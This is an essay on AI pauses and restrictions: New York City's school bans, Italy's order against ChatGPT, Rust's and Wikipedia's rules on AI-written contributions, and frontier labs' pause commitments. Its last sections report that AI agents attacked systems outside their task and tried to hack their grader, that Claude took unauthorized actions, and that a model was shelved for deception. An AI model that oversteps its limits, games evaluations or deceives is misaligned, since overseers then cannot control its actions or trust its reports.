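Banks promised to replace the block with examples of good practice, a toolkit for teachers and a place for schools to share what they found. In October the school system announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, *180 Degree Turn*, 2023). However, ChatGPT was still on the restricted list in September 2023, and individual schools could ask the department to unlock it (City & State, *New York City schools are embracing AI. Lawmakers had some questions*, 2023). Banks had described the original block in essentially the same way. His reversal changed what the department encouraged schools to do more than it changed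 the rule.

### A second pause in 2026

Officials told the city council in 2023 that they would finish a set of AI policies for all grades by June 2024. The school system released its first citywide guidelines on March 24, 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels. Some schools had written their own rules while they waited.

Many parents wanted a pause instead. A petition by the campaigner Leonie Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked the city to sign no new contracts for AI products and to stop using those that students worked with or that mined student data. In April 2026, protesters delivered more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. In June, 29 of the 51 city council members asked for an immediate pause until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails"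 with public and expert input.

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from 2-K, its classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city also said it would drop more than 38 classroom programs or switch off their AI features. Students with disabilities and those still learning English may use the tools they need, and teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade.

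High schools have more freedom. Up to 50,000 of their students may use one of five approved programs, mostly for less than an hour a week, and any high school may apply to take part. Hidalgo (2026) reports in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that ChatGPT and similar chatbots are blocked in every grade. In 2023 any school could ask to use ChatGPT, but elementary schools now cannot opt out of the pause.

This time the pause has an end date. A coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts will advise on what should follow and report in April 2027, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. When a reporter asked why the city had not chosen the two-year pause that parents wanted, Mamdani replied that the city would extend the policy if the results showed a need (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

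Those results may not help much with the main decision, because the pilots involve teenagers and will reveal little about whether an AI reading tutor helps or harms a seven-year-old. The coalition could compare younger children's progress before and during the pause, but Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using. The coalition will probably have to rely on research from elsewhere, and Mamdani has said that he distrusts studies paid for by AI companies.

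Los Angeles, the second-largest American school district, followed much the same course. It blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, was considering a more permissive policy by August 2023, and announced a moratorium the same week New York did (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

### Italy's nine conditions

On March 30, 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI was collecting people's data without telling them and without a legal basis, and that it did not check users' ages. In a press release reprinted by VareseNews (2023), the regulator said it was stopping ChatGPT until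 the service complied with privacy rules.

The order concerned data, but OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing what they typed, so it blocked access from Italy. It also offered to cooperate. The regulator's board held a video meeting with the company's managers on April 5, and six days later it published a list of what OpenAI had to do. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by April 30:

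1. Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT.
2. Let people in Italy object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties.
3. Let them ask for corrections when ChatGPT produced false information about them, or for the erasure of their data if correction was technically impossible.
4. Show users a privacy notice before they registered, or when existing users first returned.
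5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest.
7. Ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on websites by May 15, and to submit by May 31 a plan for proper age checks. The checks had to start by September 30 and keep out children under 13, as well as older minors who lacked a parent's consent.

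The regulator would suspend its order once OpenAI met the first seven conditions. ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days before the deadline and about four weeks after the order. OpenAI had published the notice on training data and made its privacy policy easier to find. It had also given users throughout the European Union a form to opt out of having their data used for training (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*), so the Italian pause also benefited people in countries that had never paused the service.

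### The fine and the court

The regulator kept investigating after the service returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It concluded that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, started training without first identifying a legal basis, informed people poorly and had no way to verify ages. It also found that OpenAI had never carried out the information campaign required in April 2023.

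OpenAI appealed. A judge suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the court in Rome annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). EU law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian regulator formally opened proceedings. The regulator argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court held that the regulator should have handed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet reached a final decision.

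The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in comments quoted by PPC Land. The ruling concerned the fine and the second campaign, not the 2023 pause. But it suggests that the Italian regulator could act alone partly because OpenAI was so new to Europe. A similar complaint about ChatGPT today would ordinarily go to Ireland's regulator.

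### A list and a change of mind

At first, Italy's pause was almost as open-ended as New York's, since "until it respects privacy rules" could mean anything from a new web page to retraining the model. On April 11, the regulator listed exactly what OpenAI had to do. If OpenAI had missed the deadline, the pause would have continued rather than expired. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could meet all seven conditions by itself, whereas the end of California's nuclear pause depends on the federal government.

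The pause ended quickly partly because the regulator asked for things a company could do in under three weeks. An age gate that relies on users' own answers will not stop a child who lies. The fifth condition made OpenAI name a different legal basis but left open whether that basis was valid. By postponing these harder matters, the regulator gave up much of its leverage. OpenAI met the conditions for returning, but the regulator later accused it of ignoring one that fell due after its return, and the court annulled the fine.

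New York could not have copied this list, because no form or notice from OpenAI would have made students think for themselves. But the department could have set conditions for itself, such as having classroom rules ready before it told schools to embrace the technology. Instead, Banks reversed the policy in May 2023, and the guidelines followed 34 months later. His decision also did not commit his successors to anything, so when parents and council members pressed for a pause in 2026, the city had no earlier finding to weigh against their request.

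### Lost work and ways round the blocks

Because Italy's interruption was sudden, researchers could measure what people lost. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky examined the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy after the order with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian programmers' output fell by around half on the first two working days, then recovered.

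The same study found that Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose, based on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The recovery therefore does not show that programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT, and some of the lost time may have gone into finding a way back to it.

The drop is also uncertain. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and also measured the quality of their code. They found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This second study is larger, and it suggests that the earlier figure of one half is a poor guide to how much harm the pause did. Neither study covers uses of ChatGPT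 other than programming.

New York's block covered only the department's networks and devices, so students could get round it without special tools. They could use ChatGPT on a phone with a mobile connection or on a computer at home, where they wrote the essays that teachers were worried about. New York State has since banned phones in schools, but the 2026 moratorium does not cover use at home either. When a reporter raised the problem of cheating at home, Samuels said that schools had been dealing with it "for quite a few years" and that the department would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents.

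## AI-written contributions at Rust and Wikipedia

New York's teachers worried that students would hand in work they had not thought about. Volunteer projects have the same worry about strangers who send them code and text. With AI, anyone can produce a long, polished contribution in minutes, but somebody still has to check it. In 2026, groups within two large projects, the programming language Rust and the encyclopedia Wikipedia, restricted AI-written contributions.

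Both projects are federations whose parts largely govern themselves. Rust's Leadership Council is made up of representatives from the main teams and delegates much of its authority back to them, according to the Rust Project's *Leadership Council*. At Wikipedia, the volunteer editors of each language edition write that edition's rules, while the Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, runs the website.

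Someone who wants to change Rust submits a pull request, a proposed edit that a reviewer reads before it is merged into the official code. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, counted 1,281 open pull requests in Rust's main code repository. Rust had too few reviewers even before AI. A polished pull request used to be good evidence that its author had worked hard, understood the code and might stay to help, so reviewers were reluctant to reject one. It is no longer evidence of any of these. Some authors paste a reviewer's questions into a chatbot and paste back the answers.

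Other open-source projects, which let anyone read, change and share their code, have the same trouble. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links a growth in contributions to the ease of generating code. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes how one person filed 120 seemingly valid bug reports within minutes at QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long and came with its own test program, but after reading it Bennée still could not tell whether the fault was serious.

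### A proposal for the whole of Rust

On May 4, 2026, *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026) proposed restricting the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in every part of Rust. The proposal is known as RFC 3959, after the "requests for comments" in which Rust's contributors discuss major decisions. Under its first version, contributors could use AI freely for trivial changes but would have to disclose any larger use. Reviewers would treat AI output as spam if nobody had properly checked it.

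Ten days later clarfonthey tightened the proposal to disallow all non-trivial use. If a contributor disclosed such use, the project would reject the contribution but impose no other penalty. Repeated lying would break the project's code of conduct. clarfonthey made the change mainly because of news that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would draw on a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. A May draft hosted by the Rust Project (2026) describes how the centre's gas turbines pollute the air of a historically Black community. The draft also objects to companies' use of other people's work without permission and to the low pay of data workers in Kenya.

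In Herzog and Parson's terms, the dispute was largely one of principle, and better AI models would not have resolved it. The case for the ban did not depend mainly on the quality of the code. Legal risk also played little part in the argument, since the Rust Foundation's lawyers had no significant concerns about accepting AI-written code.

According to the same draft, everyone on Rust's teams, including keen users of AI, condemned careless AI contributions, but they disagreed about careful ones. Several people wrote in the discussion that they would contribute to Rust only under a strict policy. Other contributors had said earlier that they would ignore a ban and keep quiet about their use of AI.

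Nelson had already proposed a narrower policy in April that covered only the main repository. After a debate of more than 3,000 messages, Nelson, writing as jyn514 (2026) in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, argued that getting the whole project to agree was nearly impossible. Rust makes decisions by consensus, and nobody has the power to impose a rule on everyone. Some members find AI valuable, while others think its effects on society and the climate rule out any use. Even the narrower policy needed approval from about 30 people, which Nelson called a "nightmare". Nelson still thinks Rust would benefit from a project-wide policy, particularly for its forums and for repositories without their own rules.

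On June 11, the Leadership Council took RFC 3959 off its discussion list. A council member explained that the council had nothing concrete to decide, but that someone could nominate the proposal again once the narrower policy was settled and there was a specific request for the council. The teams adopted that policy in August, so only a specific request was still needed.

In August the council was also still considering a committee that would write AI rules for the whole project. The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026) describes a group of four or five people with differing views, chosen so that every contributor would feel comfortable approaching at least one of them. Hundreds of people would then not have to agree on the rules, but they would still have to trust the committee. At the end of August the Rust Project (2026) listed the new policy among its recent news and did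 not mention the committee.

### What five teams adopted

The five teams that adopted Nelson's policy are responsible for the compiler (the program that turns Rust code into something a computer can run), the standard library, the type system, the documentation tool and the build system. Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, contributors may use AI to answer questions, analyse, check and suggest, "but not to create". In practice this means:

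| Use of AI | Rule |
|---|---|
| Anything that only the user sees, such as a summary of a long discussion or a private check of a draft | Allowed |
| Corrections of typos and other changes that could hardly be written differently | Allowed if disclosed |
| Finding bugs | Allowed if disclosed and if a person has verified the bug |
| Translating a message | Allowed if disclosed, preferably with the original attached |
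| Automated reviews of other people's code | Allowed if a maintainer has approved the tool, and only as advice |
| Writing comments, bug reports, documentation or the compiler's error messages | Banned |
| Letting an AI review decide whether to accept a change | Banned |
| Writing code for the project | Allowed only within an experiment |

AI-written text, such as a page of documentation drafted by a chatbot, still counts as AI-created even if a person rewrites every sentence, on the theory that the first draft sets a style that is very hard to change. But a programmer may ask a chatbot for several solutions, learn from them and then write a new one from scratch. Contributors may also quote AI text in a comment if they mark it clearly and their own words make sense without it.

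The policy also protects people who do not want to use AI. Teams it covers may not set up a process that only an AI can carry out, and instructions must be written for people first. Reviewers do not have to look at AI-written code unless they have volunteered to.

### The experiment and its automatic stop

The experiment allows AI-written code that is pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested and well-reviewed. Suppose a newcomer wants to use AI to improve the tool that checks links in Rust's documentation. Following the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, she first asks for a reviewer in a chat channel, describing her experience and the problem she wants to solve. If someone volunteers, AI may write the code, but she must write the documentation comments, the description of the change and the disclosure herself. She must also test every unusual case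 that she or the reviewer can think of, and both must fully understand the code.

She could not do the same with the trait system, the part of the compiler that works out which operations each type of data supports. A mistake there might break Rust's central guarantee that ordinary code cannot corrupt a computer's memory. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing, and AI is very good at writing code that looks plausible. Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from this restriction, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption.

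The experiment pauses AI-written code by default, but a reviewer can lift the pause for one change at a time. New York's schools had to ask their department for an exception in 2023, whereas at Rust the reviewer who will check the code can grant one. This keeps the extra work voluntary, but a newcomer who cannot interest a reviewer cannot contribute AI-written code, however good it is.

Reviewers label each AI-written change, and the results go to a private channel open to all members of the organisation. The teams want to know whether people are doing useful things with AI, whether they are learning, and whether they contribute again. The experiment is supposed to inform later rules, but it has no expiry date, and no particular result would end it.

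The policy includes an automatic stop called a circuit breaker. If more than half of the changes merged in a six-week window (the length of Rust's release cycle) are AI-created, reviewers may not merge any more AI-created changes until at least ten days have passed and the share has fallen below half. The teams wanted to prevent AI from overwhelming the code or becoming necessary in practice for contributing.

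Suppose reviewers merge 1,000 changes at a steady rate over six weeks, and 510 of them are AI-written. Reviewers then stop merging AI code. If people's own changes keep arriving at the same rate, after two days about 24 of the AI-written changes have dropped out of the six-week window, leaving 486 against 490 written by people. The AI-written share is already below half, so the stop would usually last the ten-day minimum. The teams are supposed to use that time to discuss how the experiment is going and whether the rules need changing.

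Most of the earlier pauses needed a vote, a court or an official's decision to begin or end. This one needs only a count, which the policy recommends automating so that nobody can accuse the teams of applying the pause unevenly. However, the count depends on honest labels, because undisclosed AI code looks like human work. It also includes only merged changes, so reviewers could spend a great deal of time reading and rejecting bad AI-written pull requests without triggering the pause.

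### Who is bound, and how the policy can end

The policy binds only the teams that ratified it, and only in the main repository. A team that does nothing keeps its own rules, so the policy is opt-in for the project as a whole. The teams in charge of the language's design and of its "editions", the periodic updates to the language, have not ratified it. The policy therefore does not cover the language team's proposals and reports, even in the main repository. Other repositories can set their own rules.

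One such repository holds Clippy, a tool that points out common mistakes in Rust code. Clippy's *LLM Usage* adopts the main repository's policy along with any later updates. An opt-in policy can spread this way without a project-wide decision, but only where a team chooses to adopt it.

Small corrections to the policy need only ordinary approval. Adding or canceling a rule requires two approvals from each ratifying team and no objections from any of them. The ratifying teams can dissolve the policy through Rust's formal approval process, and the Leadership Council can dissolve it if someone presents evidence that the policy is actively harming the project. If the council creates the planned committee, any policy the committee sets will take precedence.

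Nelson wanted the policy to be easier to change than it had been to adopt. It probably is, since two approvals per team are easier to get than 30 in total. But a single objection can hold up a major change, a stricter rule than the one that has kept the whaling moratorium in place. If the procedure proves unworkable, particularly if it prevents a team from running its own affairs, Rust's council can change it, a remedy the whaling treaty lacks.

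### Wikipedia's editions decide separately

In June 2025, before the editions adopted their bans, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a trial of AI-written summaries that some readers of the mobile site would see above articles. Many editors feared that errors in the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and the foundation halted the trial. It could do so at once because it controls the software. But it does not write the rules for articles, so editors remained free to use AI in their own contributions.

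In February 2026, editors of the German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-written content, with some exceptions. Almost two-thirds were in favour. At Rust, a much smaller group of opponents could have blocked such a ban, because a few determined objectors can block a decision there.

In March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia prohibited the use of AI to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions. Editors may accept AI suggestions for basic corrections to their own writing, and they may use AI to help translate articles from other editions. They must check the result in both cases, because a chatbot asked only to improve the grammar may also change a sentence's meaning so that it no longer matches the cited source.

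Neither decision binds Wikipedia's other editions, of which there are more than 300. An edition has no ban if its editors never discuss the subject, just as a Rust team is not bound by the policy if it never ratified it. Large editions can manage this well enough, but an edition with a handful of regular editors may have more trouble checking AI-written text and fewer people to write a rule about it.

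Wikipedia could not easily copy Rust's requirement to find a reviewer first, because most edits appear immediately and other editors check them afterwards, if at all. The English edition has therefore made it easier to remove bad text. Since August 2025, its administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody checked an AI's output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that do not exist. This catches the most careless contributors, but it does not address plausible articles with real references that do not support the text.

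### Bans elsewhere, and some that did not last

QEMU banned AI-written code in June 2025, for a different reason from those given at Rust. Its contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code. AI models are trained on code under many licences, and nobody knew what rights existed in their output, so QEMU's *docs*, the proposal that introduced the ban, argued that no contributor could credibly certify this for AI-written code. QEMU would refuse any contribution that its maintainers, the people responsible for parts of the code, knew or suspected was written by AI. The idea was to start with a strict rule and relax it later.

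In May 2026, Bonzini proposed in *docs/devel* that QEMU relax its policy on AI-written contributions (Bonzini 2026). Courts had still not settled whether a project infringes copyright when an AI accidentally reproduces someone's code. But projects that accepted AI-written code had not run into serious legal trouble, and the tools had become much more useful. Bonzini proposed allowing AI only for contributions that QEMU could easily remove if a problem emerged: mechanical changes, tests, documentation and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

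Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last provision. He reasoned that if the limits were meant to spare maintainers work, a maintainer could reasonably accept the extra work in a particular case. But if they were meant to protect the whole project from legal trouble, no individual maintainer should be able to waive them. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that it could hardly be a copy of anything.

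Maydell's distinction is useful well beyond QEMU. Rust's reviewers can reasonably decide for themselves because the work of reviewing falls mostly on them, and the policy keeps newcomers' experiments away from the riskiest code. By contrast, a copyright claim against one part of QEMU would cause problems for everyone who works on the program or distributes it.

QEMU partly relaxed its ban on AI-written code in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). Contributors may now submit some AI-written code if they label it and take responsibility for it. The developers put off a decision on large changes because they had not reached agreement. Contributors must still write their own messages to maintainers, but may use AI to correct the grammar. The ban had lasted about 18 months. Its original text had anticipated changes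 as the tools matured and the law became clearer, and the tools had matured, although the main legal question was still open.

QEMU also relaxed its rule while the burden on its volunteers was growing. Bennée dates a sharp rise in bug reports to about March 2026, when AI became better at finding security flaws. The ban could do little to limit those reports, because it covered code contributions and allowed people to use AI for debugging.

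Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up computers, went further in one step by replacing its total ban on AI-written code in November 2026 with a policy of reducing such code while allowing exceptions where necessary, as Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports. Other projects decided against a ban from the start. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, voted on the question in a project-wide *General Resolution* (2026). Pogorelec's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026) reports that they rejected a ban and encouraged contributors to disclose AI use without requiring it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called a ban on AI "utterly stupid". Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that in October the Linux maintainers dropped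 their requirement to declare AI use.

Not every project is moving in this direction. In autumn 2026, a developer of QGIS, a mapping program, proposed changing its policy to a strict ban (nyalldawson, in *Add QEP428*, calls it a "NOT ALLOWED" policy). Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of copyright licences, refuses AI-written contributions "until further notice". That wording suggests the refusal is temporary but sets no date or condition for ending it.

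Debian's vote also qualifies Nelson's explanation of why Rust could not have a project-wide rule. Debian's developers disagreed too, but they settled the matter by vote. Rust had difficulty because its members disagreed deeply and, by tradition, decided by consensus. That tradition has a benefit, since volunteers who lose a vote on a question of conscience may leave.

### Liars, translators and experienced programmers

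The most common objection to all these rules is that nobody can enforce them. Good AI-written code looks much like any other code, and Rust's policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. Its purpose is to remove excuses. Once the rules are public, a contributor who hides AI use has chosen to lie, and moderators can act on the lie without working out what the contributor intended. The policy refers to anti-money-laundering rules, which work similarly. Asking a bank customer where money came from will not stop a determined criminal, but a false answer can itself be an offence.

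At Rust, contributors who lie about AI use get a warning, and those who lie repeatedly can be banned from the project. Moderators and reviewers deal with other violations as they see fit, usually by asking the author to correct the problem or by closing the pull request. These measures should deter people who want a good reputation in the project. They give less protection against strangers who submit one change under a throwaway name, though reviewers can now close such requests without a long argument. The experiment probably also encourages honesty, because contributors have less reason to hide AI use when there is a permitted way to submit the code. Under a complete ban, they could get AI-written code accepted only by lying about it.

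Rules against AI-written text can also be unfair to people who are not fluent in English. Tsirkin, arguing for AI-assisted documentation at QEMU, called AI "super helpful for non native speakers". Maydell was more worried about documentation than about code, because code has to run and pass tests, while only human readers can catch errors in documentation. Documentation should also record what the programmers intended, and an AI that works backwards from the code can describe only what the code does.

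Projects have mostly responded with exceptions for language help. A draft policy at LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, encourages people to use AI to overcome language barriers. Rust welcomes messages in any language and allows machine translation, preferably alongside the original so that a speaker of the language can correct mistakes. Rust also warns that style is not evidence of AI use, because people often wrongly accuse non-native speakers and neurodivergent people of writing like a chatbot. These exceptions meet the objection fairly well for short messages, but they help less with Rust's documentation, where someone with excellent technical knowledge and poor English is not allowed to submit a page that AI drafted.

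Disabled programmers raised a related problem in the Rust Project's forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. One, who has repetitive strain injury in both wrists, asked about speech recognition and about editors that use AI to complete a line of code. A respondent interpreted the policy as allowing speech recognition without disclosure. Completing a line usually counts as a trivial change, which contributors must disclose, but the respondent conceded that this requirement was probably excessive.

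An experienced contributor complained in the thread that the policy creates a "presumption of inferiority" around AI-assisted work. He had submitted more than 100 pull requests over a decade and believed AI now improved his code. When he asked for a reviewer, someone moved his request to a mentoring channel, which he found patronising. Another participant answered that he had managed without AI for ten years and could do so for a while longer, until the experiment produced some results.

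That answer calls for patience but doesn't address his argument. The better reply is that reviewers need to know whether an author understands the code, and they can no longer tell from a polished pull request. This justifies extra checks on strangers much more than on someone whose work reviewers have known for a decade. The policy partly reflects this difference, since new contributors are told to expect closer scrutiny and members of the organisation are trusted with critical code. But he must still find a willing reviewer before he submits anything that AI wrote. The project plans to survey maintainers and recent contributors, with questions more detailed than whether they are for or against AI.

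## Frontier AI: pauses proposed, promised and withdrawn

Volunteers at Rust and Wikipedia can decide how much AI-generated work their projects accept, but a handful of companies control how capable the next model will be. Since 2023, campaigners, employees and eventually some company leaders have called on these companies to stop or slow down. No government has ordered a pause on training frontier models. The companies promised to pause under certain conditions, weakened or dropped some of those promises, and in 2026 began delaying parts of their work.

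### Six months, for anything stronger than GPT-4

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

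The proposed pause was narrower than the letter's title suggests, because companies could keep selling their existing models and training weaker ones. They were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. But the signatories did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computing used to train it, so a rival could hardly tell whether a planned model was over the limit. It was also unclear when the pause would end, because the signatories asked for at least six months but did not say what should happen if the safety rules were unfinished by then.

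No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Governments did not impose a moratorium either, although the United States began requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Scientists doing the leading experiments had signed the Berg letter in 1974, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign this one.

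Anthropic's chief executive still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, so developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. That is a fair objection to a pause for research, but the signatories also wanted time to agree on common standards and arrange outside audits, both of which Amodei was calling for by 2026. Work on those could have started without a more dangerous model.

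### Promising to pause later

Companies instead promised conditional pauses. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability before suitable safeguards are ready, the company stops training it or holds back its release. The complaint that pausing now would be premature doesn't apply, because nothing stops until there is a specific reason. The company can end the pause by finishing the safeguards.

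Anthropic made the first prominent promise of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the containment levels of biological laboratories. Most models of the time were at level 2. If tests showed that a model still in training could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it would be at level 3. Anthropic could then continue training only with security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model, and could release it only with strong protection against misuse. It would pause either step until the required safeguards were in place.

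OpenAI published a framework with similar thresholds that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

The promises had escape clauses. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. More importantly, each company ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the rules. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. With those protections in place, it did not have to pause. But days earlier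 it had narrowed its level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by some kinds of insider.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) described this as Anthropic stepping away from one of its key commitments.

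Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company feared that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that a careful developer that had fallen behind could do little research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that the thresholds had proved hard to apply, because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. It had hoped that promises like its own would lead governments to write binding rules, but this had mostly not happened.

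In the new policy, Anthropic makes a narrower promise to delay its work if it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay under this rule would therefore rarely have to last longer than that, however dangerous the model.

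Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time he was worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision, and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week from people who otherwise disagree about AI, including some who want to speed it up.

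Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that rivals often copy a safety practice once they lose job candidates over it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains from the first race do not justify drawing others into the second.

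As critics say, the February change removed the clearest test of whether Anthropic was keeping its word. But the old promise is not known to have stopped any of Anthropic's work in more than two years, and Anthropic held back training twice within ten months of dropping it. The written policy was therefore a poor guide to when Anthropic would pause. The two delays are weak evidence that promises are unnecessary, because they were short and followed alarming incidents and public pressure.

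### The pauses of summer 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

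Then a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the program grading them, and Anthropic and other companies had similar but less serious incidents. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and some people in the industry saw the training pauses that both companies announced that summer as a direct result, according to Fortune (2026).

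OpenAI paused first, in August. Helen Toner, a former board member, welcomed the decision. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing did not mean a fixed delay and that laboratories should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That gives a pause a sensible purpose but lets the company decide how much time is enough.

Anthropic paused some of its training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and stopped work on new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. These exit conditions gave product staff who wanted to go back a reason to finish the security work.

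### OpenAI shelves one model

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, or how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

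The 2023 frameworks had described this kind of stop, in which poor test results block a release. It covered a single model and bound only OpenAI, which could keep training others. OpenAI published no conditions for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and in November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the new model still has the old one's faults or how much better it did in the same tests.

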